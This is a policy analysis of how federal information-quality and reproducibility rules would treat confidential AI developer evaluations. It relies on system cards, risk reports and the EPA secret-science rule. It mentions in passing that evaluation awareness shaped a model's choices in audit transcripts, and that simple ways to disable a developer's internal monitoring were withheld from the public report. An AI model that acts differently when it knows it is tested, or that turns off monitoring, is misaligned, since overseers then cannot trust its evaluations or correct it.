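# Confidential AI developer evaluations and federal transparency standards for risk assessments

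## What the information quality rules require and what AI developers keep private

The Information Quality Act, a United States statute passed in 2000, requires federal agencies to meet quality standards for the information they give the public. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees the agencies, wrote those standards. They require the most consequential government analyses to be reproducible, which means an agency must disclose enough about its data and methods for a qualified outsider to redo the analysis.

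Federal agencies may eventually publish estimates of the risks from advanced AI, such as how much a new model raises the odds that a small group could make a biological weapon. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, hold much of the best evidence for such estimates. They test their models for dangerous abilities and publish part of what they find. An agency that relied on those tests would be using evidence that few people outside the company can examine. OMB's guidelines and its later papers on them do not discuss tests of frontier models, so readers have to infer from the text how the guidelines apply to these tests.

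### The statute and the guidelines

The Act is section 515 of an appropriations law. Congress used it to direct OMB to issue government-wide guidelines on the quality of the information that agencies disseminate. Each agency then had to write its own matching guidelines and give affected people a way to seek correction of information that doesn't meet the guidelines, now known as a request for correction. OMB issued its *Guidelines for Ensuring and Maximizing the Quality, Objectivity, Utility, and Integrity* (the OMB guidelines) in 2002.

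In the guidelines, "quality" covers utility, integrity and objectivity. Utility is usefulness to the intended users, including the public. Integrity means that the information is secure and has not been corrupted or falsified. Objectivity covers both presentation and substance. The agency must present information accurately, clearly, completely and without bias, and identify its sources as far as confidentiality permits. The information itself must be accurate and reliable, and come from sound statistical and research methods. Formal, independent, external peer review creates a presumption of objectivity, which a challenger can rebut. But OMB added that peer review does not make a result reproducible. Reviewers can find a study defensible even if nobody else can rerun it.

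For analyses of risks to human health, safety and the environment, agencies must also adopt or adapt the principles that Congress wrote into the Safe Drinking Water Act in 1996. Under these principles, a published risk estimate gives, as far as practicable, the expected risk, upper and lower bounds, each significant uncertainty, and the peer-reviewed studies for and against the estimate. An estimate of deaths from AI-assisted weapons would presumably count as such an analysis.

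These duties apply only to information that an agency disseminates, which OMB defines as "agency initiated or sponsored distribution of information to the public." OMB gives the example of a risk assessment that an agency prepares to inform possible regulation. The definition excludes sharing between agencies, press releases, replies to freedom-of-information requests and findings in an adjudication. The duties therefore don't apply to a memo on a model's capabilities that one department sends to another and that goes no further.

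Reproducibility applies to a narrower class, influential information. This is scientific, financial or statistical information that the agency can reasonably expect to have a clear and substantial impact on important public policies or private-sector decisions. A later memorandum, OMB's *Improving Implementation of the Information Quality Act* (2019), treats information as influential when it is a principal basis for a decision, meaning that officials would find the same decision difficult to reach without it. Suppose an agency proposes to restrict a class of models and cites one developer's study of uplift, the increase in people's success at a harmful task when they have a model's help, compared with a control group. The study is influential, and therefore subject to the reproducibility standard, only if the agency would find the restriction difficult to justify from public evidence alone.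 The importance of the restriction does not by itself make the study influential.

### "Capable of being reproduced"

OMB considers influential information reproducible if it is "capable of being substantially reproduced, subject to an acceptable degree of imprecision." An analytic result meets this definition if someone else using identical methods on the same data would get similar results. OMB tolerates less imprecision in more important information.

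Many commenters on the draft feared that agencies would have to reproduce every result before releasing it. OMB replied that this was not its intent. Some commenters proposed replacing the standard with "confirmation" by other studies, but OMB rejected that as too stringent for analytic results, because an agency's impact analysis for a major rule is often the only formal analysis of its subject. Agencies must be transparent about the specific data, assumptions, analytic methods and statistical procedures they use. In OMB's view, this transparency helps catch errors, but its more important benefit is that the public can see how much a result depends on the agency's choices and can try other choices.

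So a federal estimate of AI risk could meet the standard even if nobody had ever repeated the developer's tests. A developer that ran its own test twenty times and got the same outcome each time would not, by that alone, make the outcome reproducible in OMB's sense, because outsiders would still lack the means to redo the analysis.

Reproducibility has another official meaning. In June 2025 guidance on what the administration calls gold standard science, OSTP (2025), the White House science office, describes it as the ability of independent researchers to test a hypothesis by multiple methods and consistently get results that confirm or refute it. A calculation that anyone can rerun from a published spreadsheet meets OMB's definition even if the finding doesn't hold up when tested by other methods.

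### Data, results and borrowed evidence

The guidelines distinguish original data, which researchers collect, from analytic results, which are computed from those data. For analytic results, agencies must generally be transparent enough for a qualified member of the public to undertake an independent reanalysis. OMB forbids agencies from requiring all original data to be reproducible. It leaves agencies to decide, with the relevant scientific communities, which kinds of data can practicably meet that requirement. OMB's examples of data that cannot are radiation exposures after Chernobyl, which nobody can recreate, and clinical trials of failed treatments, which may be unethical to repeat. In *Improving Implementation of the Information Quality Act* (2023), a set of answers to agencies' questions, OMB restated that agencies should generally hold analytic results to a higher standard of reproducibility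 than original data.

The record of a model attempting a set of tasks is original data. The success rate that the developer computes from the record is an analytic result, and so is any probability of harm that an agency derives from the success rate. A hypothetical case in the guidelines suggests that an agency could not get the gentler treatment given to original data by calling the success rate its raw data. In OMB's example, an agency bases a far-reaching regulation on five peer-reviewed studies that were disseminated years before. Before it publishes the proposed rule, the agency must check whether the analytic results stated in those studies, and not only its own calculations from them, meet the reproducibility standard. By the same reasoning, a developer's reported success rate would count as an analytic result when an agency uses it in a federal estimate.

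The five studies also show why an agency takes on responsibility for evidence it borrows. The guidelines do not cover what a company publishes on its own account, or an opinion that an agency clearly presents as someone else's. Nor do they cover a company's document that an agency merely links to, since linking does not count as dissemination. They do apply when the agency relies on outside information in a rulemaking, risk assessment or policy, because, as OMB put it, such use gives the appearance of representing the agency's views. Under the 2019 memorandum, an agency that creates influential information from non-government sources should tell the public the scope of the data, how the source generated them, and whatever else people need to reproduce the agency's conclusions. Even when an agency cannot see the data behind a published analysis, OMB holds it responsible for judging whether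 they are fit for the purpose.

At least one agency with a direct interest in AI, the federal standards institute NIST (2019), has committed to complying with the memorandum's updates. A bill in the U.S. Congress, the *Information Quality Assurance Act of 2025* (2025), would require OMB to update the guidelines themselves within a year of enactment. It passed the House in February 2026 and went to the Senate, according to the bill tracker Legisletter's *H.R. 6329*.

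### The parts of a developer evaluation

A developer evaluation is a test of a model's capabilities, behaviour or safeguards that the developer runs or controls. To rerun or even judge one, an outsider needs the test items, which may be questions, programming tasks, simulated computer networks, or the assignments given to volunteers in an uplift study. The outsider also needs to know the elicitation, which is the prompts, tools, fine-tuning and computing effort that the testers used to draw out the model's full ability. Poor elicitation makes a capable model look weak, so a finding that a model cannot do something is only as reliable as the elicitation used in the test.

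A test score applies to the particular model version that the testers ran, and the public may never get to use that version. A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model, and Anthropic is the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model in two configurations, with stricter safeguards on Fable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 includes a test of covert influence campaigns that used a variant with reduced safety training. METR (2026), an independent group that evaluates frontier models, assessed Claude Mythos 5.2 before release using a snapshot that appears in another METR report as "Model 3 Early".

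An evaluation also includes scoring, which requires a rubric and a judge to apply it, often another AI model. The raw transcripts record everything the model wrote and did, including its written reasoning where the testers could see it. The threshold for concern is the level of ability at which the developer considers the model dangerous enough to need stronger protection. The Mythos 5.1 card uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic judges, "with some uncertainty," that the model has reached CB-1, at which it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known weapon, but not CB-2, at which it could replace the rare expert talent that novel weapons require.

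The most systematic account of how much of this reaches the public is *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026), a position paper addressed to a large machine-learning conference. For each of five kinds of safety claim, the paper describes what a reader would need to evaluate the claim and what developers typically leave out. The table draws mainly on this paper.

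| Part of the evaluation | Usual treatment in public documents |
|---|---|
| Test items | Omitted, unless the test is a public benchmark |
| Elicitation | Summarised, without enough detail for a rerun |
| Model version | Published by name, though outsiders may have no access to the version tested |
| Scoring | Headline scores published, rubrics and instructions to raters often missing |
| Raw transcripts | Omitted, apart from selected examples |
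| Threshold for concern | Published in words, mostly without the reasons for setting it there |

Vishwarupe and colleagues call the overall pattern an "evidential inversion". An ordinary image-recognition result comes with code, weights and a fixed test set, while a claim that outside testers found no dangerous uplift in biology comes as a paragraph of prose, almost never with the protocol. They advocate a reform, and their table describes types of claim without counting documents, so it is better evidence that the pattern exists than of how common it is.

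### Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, is an example of this in a document that discloses a lot. Under the company's voluntary safety policy, a risk report goes beyond test scores to make a case for how large the overall danger from its models is. This one runs to 186 pages and covers events up to 15 July, according to *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long and often sceptical commentary by the blogger thezvi. The commentary still credits the company with revealing much that it did not have to.

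Some of its contents are specific. On a test of how far models can substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, thezvi reports scores of 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5, 54.8% for Claude Mythos Preview and 62.8% for an unreleased system that Anthropic calls Model 2. Model 2 is for internal use only, so nobody outside the company can run the test on it, however much Anthropic publishes about the method.

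The thresholds are also public. Anthropic used to set its trigger for novel weapons at AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, and has since moved it to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company concluded its models may give relevant threat actors significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. Readers can see that this conclusion depends on the threshold's wording, which is the kind of analytic choice OMB wanted the public to be able to examine. However, they cannot check the underlying tests to see how close the models came to meeting the threshold.

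Outsiders cannot check other parts of the argument at all. One numbered claim in Anthropic's report is that the specific processes used to train the models are somewhat unlikely to have produced hidden and pervasive misalignment, meaning harmful tendencies that would show across many situations. thezvi singles out this claim, and a neighbouring one about the company's experience with deliberately adversarial training, as especially hard for an outsider to evaluate. This is unsurprising because the company's policy expressly allows it to redact training methods. According to The Next Web, the report also has a redacted incident, and the trust that can demand an external review of it had not done so.

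METR reviewed one section of the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used only the internal version of the report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The reviewers could check Anthropic's reasoning against a fuller text than the public has, but not against the transcripts. METR has had more access on other occasions. For its assessment of Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) received scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with a staff member, and ten business days of access to the model with its reasoning visible. Its main evidence was still what the company had told it.

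Redactions at least show readers that something is missing. The contents list of Anthropic's February 2026 report has an entry that reads only "Appendix redacted", and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* records that its reviewers saw five passages that the public version lacks. Omissions are harder to spot. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the Mythos 5.2 system card, in which Anthropic reports that awareness of being tested shaped the model's choices in 43% of the transcripts from one audit. The card gives the scoring scale but, cheema argues, little or no estimate of how that awareness changed the model's behaviour, which readers need in order to judge how far to trust the other results. Members of Congress do not always get full answers either. A follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Casar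 lists questions that Anthropic had not fully answered about security incidents involving its models, including which models and evaluation types its review of 141,006 test runs had covered, what prompts the models received, and what their reasoning traces show.

### Why developers withhold

Developers withhold material for several reasons, and a single redaction can have more than one. Commercial secrecy is the most familiar. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says the company will redact sensitive details about matters such as its training methods, which rivals could copy, and the organisations it works with. Much of this is what US law calls confidential business information, meaning commercial information that law or policy protects from public release.

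A good test of whether a model can help make a pathogen contains questions, model answers and marking notes that might help someone make one. Anthropic gave this as a reason for redacting text in its 2025 pilot report, along with commercial sensitivity where disclosure was "not justified by any commensurate public benefit." But it showed METR all the redacted text and asked whether the redactions were appropriate.

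Security covers information that would help someone defeat a safeguard, such as a list of prompts that get past a model's filters. For example, only the unredacted version of the August 2026 report describes simple ways to disable Anthropic's monitoring of how its models behave inside the company. Anthropic wanted to keep those details out of search indexes and training data, from which a later model might learn them.

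Developers also keep test items private so that later models don't train on them. Developers train models on text gathered from the internet, and if test items appear there, a later model may have seen the answers. Its score then measures memory instead of ability. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether keeping the items private prevented this. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite a 2025 index of company transparency in which no major developer adequately disclosed the overlap between its training data and its tests.

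An agency would benefit from asking which reason for secrecy applies, because some reasons allow more disclosure than others. A trade secret must be kept from competitors, but a developer could still share it with a university statistician bound to confidentiality. Private test items only need to stay off the internet, and the developer can publish them once it retires the test. Hazardous material allows the least disclosure. Vishwarupe and colleagues say that even confidential review may not be feasible for live tests of uplift towards chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In that case, they would bar authors from using the result to justify a release.

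A federal risk estimate that rests on such evaluations might meet the standard for influential information, or it might be open to challenge because outsiders cannot check its inputs. One view is that confidential evidence can satisfy the rules, which already make some provision for data that an agency cannot release. A more sceptical view is that evidence the public cannot check should carry little weight in a federal estimate, however carefully it was produced. A third view is that evidence this sensitive belongs in the government's security channels, entirely outside the information quality rules.

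## The case that confidential evidence can satisfy the rules

The argument that a federal risk estimate can rest on private AI tests begins with the preamble to OMB's 2002 guidelines. There, OMB noted that agencies sometimes disseminate data they did not collect, from sources that change constantly and may be confidential. OMB told agencies to document their methods, review the methods behind the data, consult experts and users where appropriate, and keep users informed about corrections, but it did not tell them to stop using such data. On this view, a developer evaluation is another confidential source, and an agency that handles it this way can comply with the guidelines.

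Suppose a developer recruits volunteers, gives half of them access to a model, and measures how much better that half does at planning a dangerous laboratory procedure. An agency makes this uplift study a principal basis for a proposed restriction on such models, so the study counts as influential. The developer lets the agency's staff examine everything but refuses to publish the tasks, transcripts or prompts. A few sentences in the guidelines mostly determine whether the agency can still cite the study.

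### Trade secrets and the reproducibility standard

OMB's guidelines are less strict about original data than about analytic results. Agencies may decide which types of data can practicably meet a reproducibility requirement "given ethical, feasibility, or confidentiality constraints." The transcripts and the volunteers' answers are original data. After consulting the relevant scientists, an agency could therefore exempt transcripts of dangerous-capability tests, as a type of data, from that requirement, though OMB would still expect the agency to be highly transparent about them in other ways.

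The measured uplift is an analytic result, so the default is enough openness for a qualified member of the public to redo the analysis. OMB immediately qualified that default, saying that publishing data and methods helps show that a result is reproducible, but that objectivity "does not override other compelling interests such as" trade secrets, intellectual property and personal privacy. After commenters raised intellectual property, OMB clarified that it counts as such an interest.

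Trade secrets would cover much of what developers withhold for commercial reasons. The words "such as" leave room for other interests, and an agency could plausibly include hazardous biological details or ways around a safeguard. It would be harder to include test items that a developer keeps private only so that later models don't train on them, because that secrecy serves good test design and is less obviously the kind of confidentiality protection OMB had in mind.

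OMB also thought that an analysis could sometimes be reproducible even if its data were confidential, or if the analysts kept a computer model or another research method secret to protect intellectual property. An agency can ask a qualified party to replicate the result with the same materials, under the same confidentiality protections as the original analysts. OMB cited a reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities study of air pollution and mortality as a precedent. In the uplift example, a university statistician could sign a confidentiality agreement, rescore the volunteers' answers and recompute the effect.

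The guidelines' general duty is to make reproduction easier for "qualified third parties," and this statistician is plainly one. The more detailed paragraph on analytic results refers to "a qualified member of the public," which a critic could read more narrowly as someone whom neither the agency nor the developer has picked. But that reading would rule out OMB's own example of how a secret result can meet the standard, which relies on the outsider under a confidentiality agreement.

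The standard requires only that a result can be reproduced, so the agency could publish before the statistician finishes. A firm agreement to give a statistician access might be enough. An agreement that the developer could cancel at will would be much weaker support, since canceling it would remove the means of reproducing the result.

Where "public access to data and methods will not occur," agencies must apply "especially rigorous robustness checks" and document them. A robustness check tests whether a result holds when the data, methods or assumptions change. OMB gives the example of testing whether a statistic is sensitive to the choice of analytic method. The agency with the uplift study might check whether the effect holds under a stricter scoring rule.

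It is not entirely clear when this duty applies. The guideline applies it when there is no public access, so read literally it covers the uplift study even after the statistician has reproduced the result in confidence. In the preamble, OMB ties the duty to cases where reproducibility will not occur, which would excuse the agency once the statistician had reproduced the result, though a cautious agency would still run the checks.

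OMB left each agency to define its own robustness checks and decide how fully to document them. It also asked agencies to address in their guidelines how far they expect confidentiality to limit reproduction. An agency that expects to use developer evaluations could therefore settle its checks before it has a particular study it wants to cite.

Whatever the reason for secrecy, the agency must still disclose "in all cases" the specific data sources it used and the specific quantitative methods and assumptions. Here, the agency would have to name the developer's study, explain how it computed the effect, and state any assumption it made in applying results from volunteers who plan a procedure to attackers who carry one out.

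### When a study fails the standard

In OMB's hypothetical case of the five peer-reviewed studies, the agency "may still rely on" a study that does not meet the reproducibility standard, as long as the study satisfies "the transparency standard" and the agency, where applicable, discloses its robustness checks. If the study does not meet the transparency standard either, the agency should leave it out of the proposed rule.

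OMB did not define "the transparency standard" in that passage, but the term most sensibly refers to the lesser duty that applies in all cases, to disclose sources, methods and assumptions. It can hardly mean enough openness for an outsider to redo the analysis, because a study that open would have been reproducible and needed no exception. If this reading is right, the example is the best support in the guidelines for using confidential evidence, because OMB considered a major regulation that rested on results no outsider could reproduce and permitted it on conditions.

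The fit with a developer evaluation is imperfect, though, because all five studies had passed the kind of peer review that creates a presumption of objectivity. Developers, by contrast, publish many of their evaluations in their own system cards without a journal's review. An agency could commission a review itself. Under its 2019 memorandum, OMB requires agencies to follow its peer review rules when they support policies with outside scientific data or models. It wants reviewers to evaluate the objectivity of the underlying data and how far the conclusions depend on assumptions. Reviewers could not do that for the uplift study without seeing the confidential material. But the 2002 guidelines also call for agencies to conduct reviews "in an open and rigorous manner," and a panel working under confidentiality agreements would have more difficulty with the openness than with the rigor.

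### Outside data in the 2019 memorandum

Under Update 3.2 of OMB's 2019 memorandum on applying the guidelines, an agency that has used specialised computer code in an analysis should publish it, "if consistent with applicable law and policy." In the uplift example, this would cover a program that the agency's staff wrote to turn the measured effect into a yearly probability of an attack. The agency could probably release that program without exposing any of the developer's information. The update does not obviously cover the software the developer used to run the test, because the agency did not perform that part of the analysis.

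Update 3.3, on information from outside government, requires agencies to tell the public how a non-government source generated its data, but its examples help the case for confidential evidence. OMB lists data that industry submits at an agency's request and data that agencies buy, such as credit-card transactions and utility companies' records of water and energy use. Companies presumably sell such records on terms that stop an agency from republishing them, yet OMB treats them as ordinary sources for policy.

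In update 3.4, OMB tells agencies to prioritise wider access to the data and models behind influential information. It also requires every data disclosure to respect legal and policy protections for proprietary data and confidential business information. An agency would therefore comply with the update if it withheld a developer's trade secrets and published what it could.

Supporters of confidential evidence might also cite update 3.5, on tiered access, but it helps them less directly. Under tiered access, an agency keeps versions of a dataset at different levels of detail. Anyone can use the least detailed version, while approved researchers can examine the full records in a secure room or its online equivalent. Some systems run a researcher's query and return the answer without revealing individual records. OMB hoped tiered access would let outsiders replicate analyses and try other assumptions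 while seeing only the data they need.

OMB wrote that passage to address the risk of disclosing personally identifiable information, and the surrounding discussion is about re-identification, or working out which person a record describes. Extending tiered access to trade secrets is an inference, but a reasonable one, because OMB had already accepted in 2002 that an outsider under a duty of confidentiality could work with secret methods. However, not every technique works as well for trade secrets. A statistician can blur one patient's record and barely change the average, but blurring a secret prompt may remove what produced the score. Secure rooms and query systems therefore look more useful for developer evaluations than blurred copies.

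### Executive Order 14303

President Trump's Executive Order 14303, *Restoring Gold Standard Science* (May 2025), pressed agencies harder to publish. Section 4(b) requires agency heads to make public the data, analyses and conclusions behind influential scientific information, and the models they used to generate it, including source code where applicable. Staff need the agency head's written authorisation to withhold those models under exemption 5 of the Freedom of Information Act, which protects internal government deliberations.

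Agency heads must publish only "to the extent practicable and within the agency's authority," and consistently with policies that protect national security or "sensitive personal or confidential business information." The Department of Justice advised in *New Executive Order on “Gold Standard Science”* that this wording continues to protect whatever falls under the Act's exemption 4, which covers confidential commercial information. In its guidance on the order, OSTP, the White House science office, likewise told agencies to make raw data and analytical tools public "when feasible and lawful."

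Section 4(b) also covers only information "within the agency's possession." The order does not define possession. On an ordinary reading, an agency does not possess transcripts that its staff read on a developer's computers and left there, so the section would not oblige it to publish them. This gives agencies a reason to avoid collecting evidence that they might later have to defend withholding. But leaving the evidence with the developer makes it harder to meet OMB's demand for robustness checks. To test whether an effect holds under different scoring, the agency's analysts need continuing access to the volunteers' answers. If they ask the developer to rerun the calculation, they must again trust the developer's word.

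An agency could perform the other duties in section 4 without releasing a transcript, although these duties have no separate exception for business secrets. Staff must document uncertainties, including how they carry through any model, and should mention the material assumptions when they communicate a model's results. The White House also tells them to weigh each piece of evidence by its quality and relevance, considering study design, fitness for purpose, replicability, peer review and transparency. On a favourable reading, secrecy lowers a study's weight but doesn't exclude it. Agency heads decide whether the order applies to national security functions.

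The bill before the U.S. Congress to update OMB's guidelines would make similar allowances. Agencies would have to publish critical factual material, meaning the data and studies that a rule depends on and that the public must be able to comment on. They would not publish anything that a statute prohibits them from disclosing. An agency that withheld material would have to explain why in the public record and describe any steps it was taking to widen access. In place of the material, it could offer a citation or description, identify whoever holds the legal right to restrict copying, and explain how to request a full copy from them. An AI developer would presumably refuse most such requests. Still, the House passed the bill on the assumption that some critical evidence would stay private.

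### How the Commerce Department applies the rules

Each agency carries out these rules through its own policies, and the Commerce Department's are the most relevant to AI. Its standards institute, NIST, houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models for the government. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announces agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI under which the centre evaluates models before release. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), which uses a different abbreviation for the centre, Scale AI has also worked with it on DualChem, a benchmark to help agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry.

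The Department of Commerce's *Gold Standard Science Implementation Plan* (2025) was its first response to the executive order. In it, NIST promised to make its scientific outputs reproducible and transparent "as feasible," and to track how many of its peer-reviewed publications come with full public datasets. The NIST chapter mentions neither CAISI nor confidential business data. The closest thing to guidance comes from NOAA, the department's weather and oceans agency, which will explore anonymised data, aggregated reporting and public summaries where statutes restrict release. An agency taking this approach to AI might publish the average uplift across several developers' studies without identifying the developers, but it would then struggle to meet OMB's requirement to disclose specific data sources.

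A year later, the Department of Commerce issued a department-wide order, *Scientific Integrity* (2026), which took effect on 19 August and leaves both the OMB guidelines and the 2019 memorandum in force. Its confidentiality section protects research subjects and people involved in misconduct investigations, but does not address companies' secrets. The department's website shortens the exceptions in the executive order to "unless restricted by law," without mentioning business information. None of this removes the flexibility OMB left for trade secrets, but an official at CAISI would find no instructions for using it.

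In its information quality guidelines, last updated in July 2026, NIST says it does not expect to disseminate influential scientific information, because it is not a regulator. If that is correct, nothing CAISI publishes would have to be reproducible in OMB's sense. The guidelines also exclude research reports, findings and data from NIST employees, although NIST expects fundamental research to meet the same quality standards.

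NIST's expectation could prove wrong, because an institute that regulates nobody can still supply the principal basis for someone else's decision, which is OMB's test of influence. NIST tells its own programme managers to apply that test. If another agency cited a CAISI report to justify an export control on AI models, the duty to check the report would fall on that agency, just as the agency in OMB's example had to check the five studies.

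There are few recent examples to draw on. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the centre has stopped publishing its research and has no permanent leader. The guidelines do not cover results that stay inside government.

### The duty to disclose methods

The case for confidential evidence is weakest on elicitation. OMB allows agencies to protect trade secrets but states no exception to the duty to disclose specific quantitative methods and assumptions. Developers may regard their elicitation methods as secret because the same prompts, tools and fine-tuning could improve a commercial product. But a test description that omits them could leave out the most important part of the method.

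The guideline is awkwardly worded, because it begins with situations in which the public will not have access to "data and methods" and ends by requiring disclosure of methods. An agency could reconcile the two by describing the method but withholding the working materials. For the uplift study, it might report that the developer used fine-tuning to stop the model refusing requests, how many hours the volunteers had, and how experts scored the answers, without printing any prompts. The preamble supports this reading, because OMB accepted there that analysts may keep computer models and research methods secret.

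But the agency must disclose "specific" methods, so its description cannot be too vague. For results from statistical models and machine learning, OMB's 2019 memorandum also sets a minimum for disclosure that includes the design parameters, the equations or algorithms, and the assumptions. That minimum covers models used to produce a result, so it does not clearly apply to a model that is only being tested. It seems to apply when a developer uses a second AI model to score the tested model's answers.

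An agency could argue instead that elicitation is not a quantitative method. It would say that prompts and tools are part of how the developer generated its original data, so the agency need only disclose the statistics it computed afterwards. This is difficult to defend because OMB asks for the "generation protocols" of non-government data in update 3.3, and elicitation is surely part of such a protocol. The agency would have to answer that the protection for confidential business information in update 3.4 limits what update 3.3 requires, but OMB does not say whether it does.

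CAISI would face a further difficulty because NIST commits to disclosing the limitations, assumptions, collection methods and uncertainties of third-party information it uses as the basis for a decision or policy. That commitment also has no stated exception, though NIST says elsewhere in the same guidelines that it will consider confidentiality where necessary.

The government's own secrecy can cause the same problem. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September 2026 that the White House had not released the voluntary framework for testing frontier models that it finalised in August. If an agency published an influential estimate based on tests under that framework, it would have to disclose any parts of the framework that amounted to quantitative methods, even if every developer involved was willing to be open.

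An agency has some leverage over developers because it can refuse to cite a study unless the developer lets it describe the elicitation. A developer whose study found little danger might agree, since it would probably like the government to cite the study, but one whose study would justify restricting its own model has good reason to refuse. The private evidence that agencies could use under the guidelines might therefore be skewed towards studies that found little danger.

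## The case that evidence the public cannot check should carry little weight

A developer that can choose which of its studies an agency may describe has some control over what the government concludes about its models. That is one reason to think that evidence closed to the public should count for little in a federal estimate, even if nobody has found a fault in it. People who work on regulatory policy and spent years fighting over air pollution research have made similar arguments, as have AI researchers who want outsiders to be able to examine the evidence about dangerous models. Neither group was writing about federal estimates of AI risk.

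### Costly rules and closed data

The regulatory argument starts from the observation that published research is often wrong. *On the Benefits and Costs of Public Access to Data* (Lutter and Zorn 2016) cites a project that repeated 100 psychology studies. Of the original studies, 97 percent reported statistically significant results, but only 39 percent of the attempts to reproduce those effects succeeded. Open data seem to help with at least one kind of error. After the *American Economic Review* tightened its rules on posting data and code, its researchers judged that outsiders could replicate all but two of the articles they examined with little or no help. Only the economics result concerns reproducibility in OMB's sense, since the psychologists ran new experiments.

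Lutter and Zorn recommend that agencies generally give the public access to the data behind economically significant regulations. The argument is strongest for expensive rules, because the people who will pay for them have the best reason to look for coding errors or doubtful assumptions in the underlying research, and they cannot do so without the data.

The dispute is older than the information quality rules. In 1970 the Food and Drug Administration advised doctors to limit their use of a class of diabetes drugs after a federally funded study linked one of them to more cardiovascular deaths. Critics of the study requested its data under the Freedom of Information Act, but the Supreme Court ruled against them in 1980 because no federal agency physically possessed the data.

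Much the same happened after 1997, when the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) based limits on airborne particles largely on the Harvard Six Cities study and a similar study by the American Cancer Society. The researchers had promised participants anonymity and refused to release the records publicly, but they opened them to a team chosen by the Health Effects Institute, which EPA and the car industry jointly fund. The team's reanalysis, which OMB later cited as a precedent, found very few coding problems and replicated the original estimates, although a few of its sensitivity tests reduced the estimated effect on deaths. Supporters of confidential evidence can fairly claim this as a success. But critics outside the team still couldn't test their own assumptions, and in 2014 EPA told Congress that it did not have enough data to replicate the results.

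In 1998, Congress passed the Shelby Amendment, which opened data from research done under federal awards to freedom-of-information requests. The amendment would not help anyone obtain tests that an AI developer paid for itself.

### The "secret science" bills

In November 2014 the House of Representatives voted 237 to 190 to pass the Secret Science Reform Act, which would have required EPA to base its regulations on public data. Lamar Smith, who chaired the House Science Committee, said that costly environmental rules should rest only on data available to independent scientists and the public (House Science Committee Republicans, 2014). The committee's Democrats replied in *House Passes another Bill to Undermine EPA* (2014) that the bill would keep EPA from using the best available science, including data that the law protects from disclosure.

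A 2017 successor, the HONEST Act, went further on confidential material. It would have barred EPA from issuing a regulation or risk assessment unless all the supporting scientific information was online in enough detail for independent analysis. The agency would have redacted trade secrets from the public version, then shown them to people who signed a confidentiality agreement. In the House debate, in the Congressional Record's *Honest and Open New EPA Science Treatment Act of 2017* (2017), Smith said that "the days of 'trust-me science' are over." Eddie Bernice Johnson, who led the opposition, asked whether a chemical manufacturer could get a competitor's trade secrets just by signing. The bill left such details to later guidance. A similar provision for AI might let one developer read another's elicitation methods, and developers would presumably respond by giving the government less information.

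None of these bills became law, but the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) did forecast the effects of excluding studies under the HONEST Act. EPA relied on about 50,000 studies a year, according to CBO's *Honest and Open New EPA Science Treatment (HONEST) Act of 2017* (2017), and opening a study's data to the required standard would cost $10,000 on average. EPA officials told CBO that they would generally not do this and would use only studies that already met the standard. CBO expected this to reduce the number of studies significantly for the first few years. The forecast was about how one administration would behave, but the reduction would have resulted from cost and format as well as secrecy, without any finding that the missing studies were unsound.

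### The EPA rule of January 2021

EPA then tried to reach a similar result by regulation. Under its 2018 proposal, EPA would have stopped relying on the most important studies of dose-response, which is how an effect changes with the amount of exposure, unless the public could get the underlying data. In 2020 EPA proposed to cover all types of data and asked for comments on whether to refuse to use studies whose data were unavailable or to give more weight to studies whose data were available. Under either option, data would count as available if outside experts had restricted access to them.

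The final rule, EPA's *Strengthening Transparency in Pivotal Science Underlying Significant Regulatory Actions* (2021), adopted the weighting option and returned to a focus on dose-response data. Staff would first review all relevant studies for quality, then identify the "pivotal science," meaning the studies that drove the requirements or the numbers, and ask whether independent experts could reanalyse the data. A pivotal study would get "greater consideration" if its data were public, or confidential but open to experts under restricted access. Otherwise it would get "lesser consideration," and EPA would publish a short explanation.

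EPA set no formula for how much less a closed study should count. Staff would consider nine factors, including the study's quality relative to the open studies, its support from other evidence, and how far the agency's conclusions depended on it. The EPA Administrator could exempt a study, for instance because confidentiality law protected its data or because a third party had already reanalysed them. EPA said that it was not categorically excluding any study and that the rule would not favour any group of stakeholders.

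If an agency applied this rule to a developer's uplift study, the study would have the same standing as an open one as long as a statistician under a confidentiality agreement could reanalyse the volunteers' answers. If the developer gave no outsider access to the answers, the study would get lesser consideration unless the agency's head exempted it. So this rule, the best-known product of the secret science campaign, would have accepted a good deal of confidential evidence.

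Firms that want to register a pesticide submit test data to EPA, often as confidential business information. After commenters warned that the 2018 proposal would prevent the agency from using these data, EPA also added a clause under which the environmental statutes would override the rule in any conflict. A developer's dangerous-capability tests look more like these pesticide data than like the Six Cities records, because a regulated company produces them and has commercial reasons to keep them private. An agency without a comparable statute for AI models could not rely on such a clause.

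### Why the court vacated the rule

EPA published the rule on 6 January 2021, two weeks before a change of president, and made it effective immediately. The Environmental Defense Fund and two other groups sued five days later. EPA had issued the rule only under its "housekeeping" authority, which lets it manage its internal affairs and allows procedural rules but not substantive ones.

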